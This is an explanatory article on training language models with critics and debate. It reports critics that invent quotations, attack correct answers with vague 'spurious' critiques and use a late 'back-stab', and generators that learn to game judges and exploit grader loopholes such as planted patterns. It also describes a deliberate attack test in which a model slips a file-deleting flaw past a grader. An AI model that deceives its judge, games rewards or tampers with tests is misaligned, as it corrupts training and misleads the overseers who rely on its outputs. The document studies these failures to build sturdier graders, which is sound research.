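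Kenton and colleagues also instructed the critic to argue for the wrong verdict with the weakened judge. The critic kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge often accepted them, but the generator still reached roughly the same peak accuracy. Correct answers presumably scored higher on average than wrong ones despite the false objections.

A model can ignore a line in its prompt much more easily than it can unlearn a habit. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test and leave the study of models that have learned to deceive for later work. The result also gives little reason to rely on prompts for safety, since the reward overrode both the generator's instruction to deceive and the critic's instruction to be honest.

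### Other remedies did worse

Two simpler remedies need no critic. In one, the judge reads two solutions to the same problem and picks the better one, which gets a reward of 1 while the other gets 0. The idea was that a correct solution might expose the faults of a wrong one. But the generator learned to game this judge faster than a judge that read one solution at a time. The judge's preferences depended on more than correctness, and comparing pairs taught the generator those preferences more efficiently. Liu and colleagues also trained a small Llama generator with a judge that compared pairs, and it too learned tricks.

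In the other remedy, the generator had to write its solution as short, numbered steps so that the judge could check them one at a time. Its accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster. Kenton and colleagues suspect that having to follow the format made the generator worse at the mathematics. Debates in which the judge could declare a draw also did no better than the judge alone.

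### Imitating training by selection

Training a model for every variant of the game is expensive, so Arcadia Alignment instead had models write many solutions and critiques and then selected among them, as training would. For each question, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. In some experiments it also wrote 20 rebuttals to each critique, which brought the total for each question to more than 50,000 calls and about $500.

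In the main experiments, the judge was Qwen3.6-35B, a smaller open model. It answered only "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was correct, and the probability it gave to "yes" was the solution's score. A generator that has learned what the judge scores highly would write high-scoring solutions more often, so selecting those solutions imitates such a generator. Selecting critiques that lower the score likewise imitates a critic that has learned to lower it.

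The method is called best-of-n. It draws n solutions at random from the pool, allowing repeats, and keeps the one with the highest score. If N solutions are ranked from worst to best, the probability of selecting the one with rank r is

(r / N)^n − ((r − 1) / N)^n

With n = 1, each of the 50 solutions has a 2% chance of being selected. With n = 10, the top solution has an 18% chance and the one ranked 25th has a 0.03% chance. A larger n therefore represents a generator that has trained for longer.

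With a critic, the researchers select in two steps. They first select among the critiques of each solution, favoring those that lead to the lowest scores, and calculate the solution's average score under that selection. They then select among the solutions, favoring those with the highest averages, and check the selected solutions against the answer key. An example with invented numbers shows how the two steps can change the outcome.

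| | Score without a critique | After critique 1 | After critique 2 | After critique 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right solution | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Wrong solution | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

The judge prefers the wrong solution when it works alone. It still does when it sees an ordinary critique, because only one critique in three exposes the error. If the critic always submits its strongest critique, the right solution wins by 0.60 to 0.35. A trained critic should therefore help when good critiques exist but are uncommon. It would do harm if the strongest critique of the right solution were false and the judge believed it.

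#### The critic helps, but selecting its best critiques adds little

The experiment used 28 questions from three sets. LiveCodeBench has programming contest problems, ARC-AGI-1 has grid puzzles of the kind Elasky and colleagues used, and miniF2F-Lean has mathematical statements to prove in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. Arcadia Alignment chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 sometimes solved but failed at least 40% of the time.

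| Task | Selecting solutions by the judge alone | Adding a critic | Adding a rebuttal as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | score rises, accuracy falls | accuracy improves | accuracy improves further |
| Grid puzzles | accuracy rises by about 20 points | accuracy improves | accuracy improves further |
| Proofs in Lean | signs of gaming | accuracy improves | accuracy falls |

The critic's advantage might come only from the extra computation. To test this, the researchers removed the critic and gave the generator a thinking budget as long as the longest debate. Using the critic still worked better for programming and puzzles, but longer thinking worked better for proofs.

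Selecting the strongest critiques or the strongest rebuttals made essentially no difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks. The same was true with other models as debaters and judges, and on 30 questions chosen at random from those that Sonnet 4.6 solved only some of the time.

This null result is weaker than it sounds because heavy selection leaves most of the weight on a few critiques, which makes the estimates noisier where an effect should be largest. Arcadia Alignment concludes that the data don't show whether optimizing the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful. The average may also hide opposite effects on different questions. On five of the ten programming questions, selection helped by favoring critiques that gave a numerical counterexample. On another, it did harm because even the best critiques failed to find a counterexample.

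In one of the questions where a stronger critique helped, a program had to calculate how many steps a random walker needs, on average, to visit every point of a network with N arms of length M. The generator had guessed a formula from the single example in the problem statement. One critique tested the formula on two arms of length 1, miscalculated the answer as 6, and concluded that the formula fit. The judge's score was 0.59. A stronger critique tested the same case, gave the answer as 4, and pointed out that the formula gives 6, and the judge's score fell to 0.

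The correct answer is 5, since the walker needs one step to reach the first endpoint and then four more on average to reach the other. The formula was wrong, but the critique that defeated it also gave a wrong number. The judge had to reply in one word without reasoning and seems to have accepted the number as given. A confident but false counterexample might just as easily lead the judge to reject a correct program.

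A follow-up comment on the study explains part of the null result. Extra critiques can help by making the average score steadier or by providing a harsher critique to select. Averaging had a large effect, while selecting the harshest critique had almost none, except on programming questions with a rebuttal. The fixed critic that did so well was therefore closer to a panel of critiques than to a single one.

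### Does the critic have to learn too?

Kenton and colleagues also tried frozen critics in preliminary runs and found that these did about as well as the judge alone, or worse. They conclude that training the critic together with the generator is essential, but they report this in one sentence, without figures. Arcadia Alignment reports its evidence for a fixed critic in far more detail, but never trained a model.

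| | DeepMind's training runs | Arcadia Alignment's selection |
|---|---|---|
| How the generator changes | its parameters change over a long run | it stays the same, and selection favors some of its solutions |
| Critiques per solution | one | up to 50 |
| Does the critic reason first? | yes, in a hidden scratchpad | no |
| Judge | reasons, then votes eight times | gives a one-word answer |
| Tasks | competition mathematics | programming, puzzles and proofs in Lean |

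The difference in the judge probably matters least. When Arcadia Alignment let the judge reason on the programming questions and sampled it eight times, the results with a critic hardly changed.

The first row probably matters most. Selection can only choose among solutions the generator would have written anyway. If the generator rarely poses as the judge at the start, it may not do so in any of its 50 solutions to a question. Training, however, can reinforce the trick a little at a time across thousands of problems. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect tricks that spread from one question to another.

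If the critic and judge are both frozen, the generator could also learn which errors the critic overlooks and make more of them, though this would show up only in a long training run. Kenton and colleagues suspect that, with strong enough training, a model will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent that source is.

When Wu and colleagues trained their models on biographies with a frozen critic, the share of disputed claims that passed the validator's check soon rose to about 81%, because the generator had learned to avoid what the critic usually attacked. With a critic that kept learning, the share rose more slowly and reached only about 60% by the sixteenth round.

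It was less clear that freezing the critic harmed the finished model. On HumanEval, the model trained with the learning critic solved only about two more of the 164 problems than the one trained with the frozen critic, which could easily be chance. A validator kept both critics from winning with false claims, so these runs provide little evidence about critics that have to persuade a judge.

Training both sides doesn't guarantee success either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two language models to play a version of prover-estimator debate, and they settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed little information. The models had only a billion parameters and sometimes failed to state a valid probability, so this is weak evidence about larger ones.

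The two main findings may be compatible. Training the critic in the DeepMind runs rewarded it for winning, but it also let the critic use whatever mathematics it learned as a generator, since one model played both roles. A frozen critic gets neither benefit and falls behind as the generator improves. In the selection experiment, the critic was always as capable as the generator, and rewarding it for winning added little. Perhaps a critic has to keep up with the generator but doesn't need to be rewarded for winning.

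One experiment could test this directly. It would train the same generator with the same judge, at the same learning rate and for the same number of updates, in five ways:

- with the judge alone
- with a frozen critic that writes one critique per solution
- with a frozen critic whose verdicts the grader averages over many critiques
- with a critic that the developer regularly replaces with the latest version of the generator, but never rewards for winning
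- with a critic trained to win, as in the DeepMind runs

Each version would need several runs that continue well past the point where the judge alone begins to fail. If accuracy held up with the averaged critiques of a frozen critic, Arcadia Alignment's result would extend to real training. If it held up only with the last two critics, the critic would need to stay as capable as the generator. If the regularly replaced critic did as well as the one trained to win, developers could drop the reward for winning, which encourages the critic to attack correct answers.

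## Does the critic learn to cheat as well?

The critic learned to cheat in both of the 2026 experiments that trained one to win over a model judge. Kenton and colleagues found that, late in the Google DeepMind runs, the critic rarely admitted that an answer was correct. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), the judge rejected more and more correct answers as training went on. The generator still improved in both experiments, and researchers disagree about how much a dishonest critic matters.

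A critic that is rewarded whenever the judge rejects an answer gains from persuading the judge to reject it, whether or not the answer has a flaw. The incentive to mislead grows as the generator improves. At the peak of the DeepMind runs, about 75% of the answers were right, and on those the critic could earn reward only if some of the judge's votes were wrong.

The order of play also favors the critic. It reads the finished answer and chooses whichever objection suits it best, while the generator has to write an answer that will survive any objection and, in the basic game, can't reply.

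Lying also doesn't damage the critic's credibility in later debates, because the judge is frozen and has no memory of earlier ones. False claims can still backfire within a single critique. Arcadia Alignment noticed that critics without a scratchpad often raised and withdrew several supposed flaws before reaching a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them.

### Praise first, attack last

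Wells and colleagues call their game "propose, critique, decide". The generator reasons in private and proposes a solution, the critic reasons in private and criticizes it, and the judge decides whether the proposal is valid. In a longer version, the generator then rebuts the criticism and the critic makes a closing statement, so the critic speaks last before the judge in both versions.

Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, played both roles. The weak judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller and older model, and the strong judge was a copy of the Qwen model. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. Each training step used eight debates on each of 64 problems, and a 100-step run cost roughly $250. For comparison, Wells and colleagues also trained the generator with no critic (consultancy) and with the answer key as grader.

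| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Generator's accuracy on new problems | rose in every run; both debate games ended between consultancy and the answer key | rose in every run, with little difference between graders |
| Correct answers rejected in the longer game | rose steeply after about 50 steps | rose more slowly and less far |

The transcripts show why the judge turned against correct answers. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotive language. It called solutions incomplete, or insufficient as proofs, without identifying a step that failed. Wells and colleagues call these spurious critiques. Such critiques are hard to dismiss because they give the judge nothing specific to check.

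In the longer game, the critic found another trick, which Wells and colleagues call a back-stab. Its first critique conceded that the proposal appeared correct, leaving the generator nothing to rebut. Its closing statement then said the proposal was wrong, when the generator could no longer answer. The weak judge seemed unable to avoid being swayed by this tactic.

These runs are weak evidence that debate trains a better generator than consultancy, because they used a single random seed and Wells and colleagues had put more effort into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts. The evidence of cheating is firmer, because the same behavior appeared with both judges. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model had nearly mastered MATH before training began. They think this is why Wells and colleagues artificially weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the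 rise in accuracy may therefore come from learning to reason within that limit.

### Why the generator kept improving

A grader that rejects most correct answers can still be useful for training. The generator learns from differences between the scores in a group, so it can improve as long as the grader rejects correct answers somewhat less often than wrong ones.

Take a hypothetical group of six right answers and two wrong ones. With a mild critic, the judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. After the critic turns harsh, the judge accepts 30% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Wells and colleagues subtract the group's mean from each score without dividing by the standard deviation, so the average advantages are as follows.

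| Critic | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Verdicts that are correct | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90% | 40% | 82.5% | +0.125 | −0.375 |
| Harsh | 30% | 10% | 45% | +0.05 | −0.15 |

With the harsh critic, most of the judge's verdicts are wrong. Training still favors right answers, but 40% as strongly as before, because the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers has shrunk from 50 points to 20.

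In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), Rad and colleagues derive a general version of this rule for GRPO. If p is the probability that the generator answers wrongly, then

rate of change of p = −η × J × p²(1 − p)² / σ

where η is the learning rate, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and J is Gupta and Joshi's factor, the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the outcome. Above zero, wrong answers die out. At zero the model drifts, and below zero it unlearns what it knew.

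The generator's progress could therefore break down in two ways. First, the critic might win so often that few groups contain both accepted and rejected answers, which leaves the generator little to learn from. If the judge accepts 3% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones, J is still positive, but about 82% of groups like the one above will consist entirely of rejections. Second, right answers might become easier to attack than wrong ones, because a careful solution that spells out every case gives a critic more to quibble with than a short, confident one. If the judge accepted 10% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, training would favor the wrong answers.

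Experiments without a critic support the milder half of this theory. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied automatic test suites that passed too many wrong answers but still favored right ones overall. Training did not make the wrong answers more common in three model families. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) made a grader err at random at chosen rates. The table gives the highest average score the model reached on unit tests, which are small automatic checks of a program.

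| | 5% of wrong answers accepted | 50% of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of right answers rejected | 0.892 | 0.878 |
| 50% of right answers rejected | 0.896 | 0.781 |

Rejecting half of the right answers did no visible harm as long as the grader still caught nearly all of the wrong ones. The lowest score came when the grader accepted half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, which makes J zero. Most of these figures come from a single run. The errors were random, whereas a critic picks its false objections for their effect on the judge, so fewer of them would probably be enough to harm the generator.

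Some of the rise in accuracy might have happened under almost any reward. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an older relative of the model that Wells and colleagues trained, gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards and 29.1 points from correct ones. Llama and OLMo models improved little with random rewards or got worse. One suspected cause is that the Qwen model had already seen the problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct 54.6% of the set, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. MATH-500 is a sample of the same collection that Wells and colleagues used, so their generator may have improved for the same reason. Training it with random rewards would show how much it improves without a meaningful reward.

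### The critic's side of the DeepMind runs

The DeepMind critic was told that misleading the judge was a direct failure of its role, but this instruction to be honest made no lasting difference. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later.

With the normal judge, the trained critic relied on two kinds of objection. It pointed to steps the generator really had skipped or left unjustified, and the judge accepted these objections. It also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These quibbles occasionally won a few of the judge's eight votes but seldom a majority.

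One failed bluff involved three logarithms that form a geometric sequence, in which each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed ratio. The generator correctly found two values of x, 64 and 1/4. Its method required a nonzero first term, so it checked the zero case separately and ruled it out. The critic called this separate check contradictory and concluded that the generator had not shown these were the only values. The judge worked through the zero case itself and found that the sequence would be 0, 1, 2/3, which is not geometric because no ratio can turn 0 into 1. It rejected the objection and accepted the answer.

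The weakened judge, which could not reason before answering, was much easier to mislead. Against it, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, using bold type and capitals for emphasis. Its valid objections were mostly about copying errors. The judge's instructions already included a direction to ignore persuasive language and a warning that the critic would look for flaws even in correct solutions, so a warning alone is a poor defense.

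#### What the word limit fixed, and what it cost

When critiques had no length limit, the critic won almost every problem just by writing long ones. Kenton and colleagues add in their blog post that the generator's accuracy collapsed in these preliminary runs. Wells and colleagues did not see this breakdown. Kenton and colleagues don't report how often right and wrong answers were accepted, so it isn't clear whether the two rates became too similar for training to be useful or training began to favor wrong answers.

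Limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words prevented the collapse. Training progressed similarly under all three limits and reached similar peak accuracy. The critic could still reason at any length in its scratchpad, but it had less room to overwhelm the judge. The limit made tricks less effective without removing the incentive to try them. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, and its critiques still included demands that the judge recognize a catastrophic and irrefutable flaw.

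A short critique may, however, be unable to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but did not measure it. It was probably minor on contest problems, since accuracy was about the same at 50 words as at 150, and one critic explained in fewer than 100 words why a sum could not reach its supposed minimum. But a flaw that depends on several distant parts of a large program could easily take more than 150 words to describe. Developers would then have to choose between a critic that can't explain the flaw and one with enough room to mislead the judge.

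### Convincing a judge of the truth

The critic's reward leveled off early in the DeepMind runs, and Kenton and colleagues wondered whether the critic could do better. In two tests, they froze the generator and trained only the critic, this time using the answer key.

In one test, the critic acted as a judge and earned reward for correctly classifying each solution as right or wrong. It learned to do this reasonably well on new problems, which suggests that its habit of attacking correct solutions came more from how it was rewarded as a critic than from an inability to recognize them.

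In the other test, the critic earned reward when the frozen judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to defend right solutions and refute wrong ones. The critic improved slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that its initial assessments may have been too hard to change. They also warn that rewards from the two tests are not directly comparable.

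The judge's stubbornness can't be the full explanation, because critics with no word limit had swayed the same judge on almost every problem. But those critics only had to push it towards rejection, which may be easier than pushing it towards the truth, since the right direction depends on the solution.

This result makes the obvious remedy, rewarding the critic for honesty, less attractive. Rewarding honesty requires an answer key, which developers don't have for the tasks where they most want a critic, and progress was slow even with one.

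### Does the critic have to be honest?

Kenton and colleagues argue that debate can work as intended even if the critic lies. Developers keep only the generator's first answer, so the critic's conduct matters only through its effect on that answer. The researchers compare the critic to a defense attorney, who makes the strongest case for a client regardless of guilt. Real flaws should usually give the critic a stronger case, and a generator that has to satisfy a judge under hostile questioning should learn to write very convincing solutions.

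Their results give this view some support. Even when the critic was told to argue for the wrong verdict, the generator's peak accuracy stayed roughly the same.

Wells and colleagues accept that someone who cares only about the proposal might tolerate dishonesty in the other turns, but write that the critic's hacking of the judge may be their most important observation. They regard it as a fault in the rules, which always reward the critic for a rejection and let it speak last, so other models trained under the same rules on other tasks should learn similar tricks.

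The disagreement is partly about how long the judge will keep favoring right answers. In the experiments, researchers could see accuracy rise because they had an answer key. A developer training a model to write research plans would see the judge reject most of them but could not tell whether it still favored good ones. Kenton and colleagues also expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder for a judge to recognize in subjective tasks than in mathematics. Even in mathematics, the judge can stop favoring right answers, since accuracy collapsed in their own runs without a word limit.

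Dishonesty could also spread from one role to the other. The same parameters produce both the answers and the critiques, so each update that rewards an invented quotation also changes the model that developers will release. Kenton and colleagues want debate to prevent this kind of spread. They fear that a coding agent rewarded for tampering with its tests could learn more generally that the ends justify the means, and they hope a critic would catch the tampering. The same reasoning should apply to a model rewarded for lying as a critic.

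There is little evidence on this so far. The DeepMind generator did not pose as the judge when it trained with a critic, although it still took shortcuts, so the critic's behavior did not obviously spread to its mathematics. But Kenton and colleagues did not test whether the trained model was more deceptive elsewhere, and they leave the link between debate and deception for later work. Using separate models for the two roles would avoid the problem but take twice the memory.

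A dishonest critic would also be of little use after training. Kenton and colleagues suggest that developers could sometimes run a full debate on a released model's answers to catch bad behavior, but a critic that condemns everything would flag good and bad answers alike.

Kenton and colleagues had hoped the critic would act like a zealous attorney, but they describe much of what it did as silly, superficial attempts to sway the judge. They now count hacking in the later turns among the main drawbacks of their method.

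### Which remedies have researchers tested?

#### Penalties for refuted critiques

Wells and colleagues suggest a large penalty whenever the generator can show that a critique is spurious. They had not tested it when they proposed it. Suppose a false objection wins 25% of the time and the generator exposes it 50% of the time, while a real objection wins 70% of the time and the generator discredits it 20% of the time. If a win earns 1 point, a discredited objection costs 1 and conceding earns 0, the critic's average reward is

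false objection: 0.25 − 0.50 = −0.25

real objection: 0.70 − 0.20 = +0.50

The critic would then do best to object only when it finds a real flaw. But the judge deciding whether the generator has exposed an objection would usually be the same one the critic was fooling. The generator also gains by discrediting every objection. If training taught it to discredit 60% of the real ones and only 30% won, a real objection would earn −0.30 on average, and an honest critic would learn not to object.

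#### Simultaneous final statements

They also suggest having both sides write their closing statements without seeing each other's. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael used simultaneous turns throughout, so each debater saw only what its opponent had said in earlier turns. After debate training, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate.

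This shows that training with simultaneous turns can help a judge, but not that the simultaneous turns caused the improvement. Also, the debaters argued for assigned answers to questions about a story, and half of the time the assigned answer was wrong. No debater acted as a critic who was free to attack anything.

Simultaneous closing statements would probably make the back-stab less effective, because the generator could use its own statement to guard against a late attack. They wouldn't prevent the spurious critiques in the shorter game, because the critic there has to read the answer before criticizing it. Kenton and colleagues tested giving the generator the last word instead, which helped the weakened judge but encouraged the generator to bluster.

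#### Checking the critic's claims

Researchers have tested this remedy in training more directly than the others, though with a validator instead of a judge that votes. In RLAC, described earlier, the critic earns nothing for disputing a claim that the answer doesn't make or one that turns out to be true. Ong and colleagues kept both checks when they adapted the method to social questions.

Checking that a disputed claim appears in the answer would also catch the invented quotations in the DeepMind runs. A program could do this by searching the solution for the quoted words, though Kenton and colleagues don't report trying it. The check would help less against the critics that Wells and colleagues trained, because a complaint that a solution is "not sufficient as a proof" contains no misquotation and can't be settled by consulting a database.

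Checking claims also adds computation to training. Ong and colleagues calculated that training the critic on every answer, as in the original method, would take 144 updates per round, compared with 18 for the generator, and about four times the computation. They trained it on a sample of the answers instead.

#### Changing the critic's reward, or the judge

In prover-estimator debate, the critic is an estimator that assigns probabilities to claims instead of attacking them. Guan and Hou trained their estimator to match the truth with a penalty of (y − p)², where p is its probability for a claim and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The training failed even though the estimator got no reward for persuading anyone, so rewarding accuracy was not enough for these very small models.

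Letting the critic agree with correct answers is a simpler change. *When does debate help a weak judge* reports tests in which critics could agree or object, and their critiques often made the judge more accurate. However, nobody had trained those critics. The DeepMind critic was also allowed to agree, but it learned during training not to, because agreeing earned almost no reward.

Wells and colleagues found that a stronger judge slowed the cheating but did not stop it. They still think developers may want to use their most capable models as judges, because researchers at the leading laboratories seem to consider recent models no less aligned with human intentions than earlier ones. The work of Elasky and colleagues suggests that the judge also has to check the critique, but they trained neither player. It is unclear whether a judge that checks claims would keep doing so against a critic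 that had learned what the judge overlooks.

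## How can a critique-based grader be tested and strengthened?

Testing a grader on a fixed set of answers measures how often it errs, but not which errors the generator will learn to exploit during training. Before training, developers can learn more by comparing the grader's weaknesses with what the generator already writes, and by deliberately trying to fool the grader. Once training starts, they also need an independent check of correctness, because they can't tell from the rewards alone which accepted answers are wrong.

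### Predicting the first exploit

To predict which flaw a generator will exploit first, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, combine what the judge accepts with what the generator already produces. They call the result a pattern's exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers showing the pattern × share of those the judge accepts

Suppose a training step uses 256 answers. One trick appears in 2% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time, so it is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. Another appears in 0.5% and fools the judge 90% of the time, so it is rewarded about 1.2 times. The second trick would look worse in tests of the judge alone, but the model should learn the first one sooner during training.

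Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems, using 14 known patterns such as a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" and a bare assertion that the answer is correct. They submitted each pattern to each judge as the answer to 471 problems. They also sampled 4,000 answers from the generator to count how often it produced the patterns. The judges worked without a critic.

Before fine-tuning, only 19 of 174,760 answers from the generator, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, showed any of the 14 patterns. Even a judge that accepted all 19 would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 such answers per step, about 70 times below the lowest exposure at which an exploit took hold. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the generator on its own correct answers with the patterns mixed in at different rates. The table shows how often each measure identified the pattern that the generator later exploited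 first.

| Experiment | Runs with an exploit | Exposure | Judge's acceptance alone | Generator's frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 patterns planted | 12 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Only two patterns planted | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The method also worked on three judges that Lyu and colleagues had held out of the main study. In eight of nine runs, the exposure threshold from the earlier runs correctly predicted whether an exploit would take hold. Ordinary accuracy predicted exploitation poorly. Of two related judges, the more accurate one (97.9% against 93.3%) accepted "{" on 63% of problems. Generators exploited it in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited the less accurate judge in only one.

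Exposure predicts the first exploit but not later ones. In three of the runs with two planted patterns, a pattern whose exposure had been below the threshold had overtaken the first exploit by step 300. The method also covers only patterns that the developer thinks to list. Newer judges resist the tested patterns better. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems and almost never accepted the others, so the researchers didn't train against it.

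The same calculation should apply to a critic, though Lyu and colleagues didn't try it. A developer would multiply how often the critic raises a particular false objection by how often the judge accepts it.

Another test, run before training, measures how often the grader prefers the worse of two answers. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* measured this selection error on artificial explanations that ranged from accurate to padded or irrelevant. It also recorded whether each grader scored them too high or too low on average. These measures, together with a short trial of how often the grader gave every answer the same score, predicted the type of failure in training, such as padding or a stall. They didn't reliably predict how much damage the failure would do.

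### Attacking the grader on purpose

A developer can also train a model to beat the grader and see whether it succeeds, but it is hard to tell which of the answers the grader rates as good are actually bad.

Suppose a developer worries that a coding model could slip a security flaw past its grader. The developer trains a copy of the model to write code that earns a high score and also deletes a marked file on a server it shouldn't be able to reach. The deletion is easy to detect afterward, but getting access to the server without the grader flagging the code takes much the same skill as a real attack. If the copy succeeds, the grader isn't safe for this work.

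Other tasks need other ways to test the grader. The developer can test a grader of forecasts on predictions about past events, with the outcomes hidden from it. Experts can spend hours checking a few test answers, though they could not do this for every answer in training. Where nobody knows the truth, the developer can train two copies of a model to give contradictory answers that both score well. If both do, the grader has rewarded at least one wrong answer. Failing to find such a pair is weaker evidence about the grader, because it may push every model towards the same wrong answer.

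An attack on a critique-based grader has to include the critic, because the generator and critic might learn strategies that earn both of them good rewards while leaving a planted flaw unmentioned. People who favor this kind of testing have not yet found a formal version that covers several models at once and has no counterexamples.

#### A test with Codenames

One experiment tried deliberate attacks on a simplified version of the party game Codenames. A language model, Llama 2 7B, received six good words and four bad ones and produced a single clue. A fixed program then guessed words in order of their similarity to the clue and stopped when it guessed a bad one. The clue's true score was the number of good words guessed.

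The graders were short programs with known flaws. A negligent grader ignored two of the four bad words, and a biased one underestimated how close two of them were to the clue. In consultancy, the model listed its target words, and the grader decided whether the guessing program would guess them all. With a critic, a second model named bad words that it expected the guessing program to guess before one of the targets, and the grader checked only these claims.

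The researchers simulated an attack by adding an incentive to score well with the flawed grader and badly with a flawless one. The table gives the average true score after training.

| Arrangement | Flawless grader | Negligent grader | Negligent grader, attacked | Biased grader | Biased grader, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 3.29 | 2.78 | 1.73 | 2.69 | 1.46 |
| Consultancy | 3.11 | 2.70 | 2.35 | 2.76 | 2.38 |
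| Critic | 2.95 | 2.95 | 2.87 | 2.60 | 2.40 |

When the negligent grader worked alone, the attack lowered the true score from 2.78 to 1.73, while the grader's estimate fell only from 4.22 to 4.00. Ordinary training would have made the flaw look much less serious. The critic made negligence harmless because the grader no longer had to look for dangerous words itself. But the critic couldn't correct bias, because a biased grader also misjudged the critic's claims.

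A weak attacker can make a grader look more robust than it is. Consultancy seemed to hold up fairly well against the trained model, whose true score was 2.35 with the negligent grader. When a simple search over many possible clues replaced the model, the true score fell to 1.09. With a critic, the same search had a true score of 3.07.

Critics in this game have little opportunity to persuade the grader, because it can settle each critique by comparing a few similarities. The results are therefore better evidence about critics whose claims can be checked than about critics that argue before a judge.

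### Repairing the criteria before training

RubricArmor uses attacks to improve a grader's list of criteria. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, start with criteria that a language model has written for a particular request, then repeat four steps:

1. An attacker writes an answer that is meant to meet every criterion but fail the task, and names its defect.
2. The grader checks that the answer passes, and a separate quality judge checks that the defect is real and serious.
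3. A repair model rewrites the criteria to catch the defect.
4. The grader checks that the answer now fails, and a reviewer checks that the other valid criteria have survived.

The loop ends after seven rounds, or sooner if several rounds in a row produce no accepted change. In one example, the only factual criterion for a question about France was that the answer name Paris as the capital. An answer that named Paris but put it in Asia earned full marks until the loop added a check for its location.

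Yang and colleagues tested the criteria on nine sets of paired answers in which the better answer was known. The table shows the average share of pairs that the grader ranked correctly.

| Source of the criteria | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| A model writes them directly from the request | 70.1% |
| Best competing method | 74.0% |
| RubricArmor, but the attacker only describes possible defects | 71.7% |
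| RubricArmor, but the answers have no deliberate defects | 72.8% |
| RubricArmor | 77.1% |

Making a model write an answer that exploited a weakness in the criteria helped much more than asking it to imagine weaknesses. A concrete answer lets the grader and the quality judge check whether the supposed weakness exists. Longer lists don't explain the improvement, since the average number of criteria on one group of tests rose only from 4.36 to 4.66.

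The researchers then trained three small Qwen models with the repaired criteria. On 13 of 15 measures, these models outperformed those trained on criteria from other methods. This result is less secure than the ranking test's, because GPT-4.1 judged the models' answers, and Liu and colleagues had found that a generator could learn to fool that judge. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that the quality judge's mistakes can end up in the repaired criteria.

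The attacker in RubricArmor is a prompted model, not the generator that will be trained, so it may find weaknesses the generator would never reach and miss ones the generator already exploits occasionally. Measuring how often the generator exploits each weakness would help a developer decide which repairs matter most. Zhao and colleagues tried training judges to reject truncated answers, but this fix has the same limitation because it covers only the tricks someone has already collected.

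### Checking during training

#### What the rewards can't reveal

Developers can't in general catch gaming by studying the training record, however closely. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for a fixed grader that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones.

Two training runs with the same questions, starting model, grader and rewards will produce the same kinds of answers, scores and parameter changes, even if every answer the grader accepts is right in one run and some are wrong in the other. An alarm based only on that record will go off equally often in both.

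The developer can't use the record to choose a correction either. Suppose the grader accepts answers A and B, one of which is wrong. Making B less likely helps if B is wrong but does harm if A is wrong. The rewards are the same in both cases, so the developer needs other information about correctness.

Warning signs can still be useful despite this limit on guarantees. Mahmoud and colleagues found one in the generator's probabilities. They showed the generator the grading criteria, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without seeing the criteria. This difference shrinks as the model learns what the criteria require. With a weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where a panel of stronger models gave its highest scores. The weak judge's scores kept rising almost to the end.

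#### Audits that correct the training

Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the accepted answers and using the results to adjust training. The obvious adjustment is to make the wrong answers found by the audit less likely, but this can also make right answers less likely, because the model produces both with the same parameters.

They avoid this by removing the part of the adjustment that would affect how fast the overall acceptance rate grows. Suppose the grader accepts 80% of all answers, with right answers making up 50 percentage points of that and wrong answers 30. If an adjustment keeps acceptance at 80% and cuts the wrong answers to 25 points, the right ones must rise to 55.

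One test of the method used a small language model that had to replace digits according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with correct final digits but wrong earlier ones. The model could therefore earn full reward by copying the hint.

| Training | Answers accepted | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| A quarter of accepted answers audited | not given | 95.2% |
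| All accepted answers audited | not given | 97.2% |

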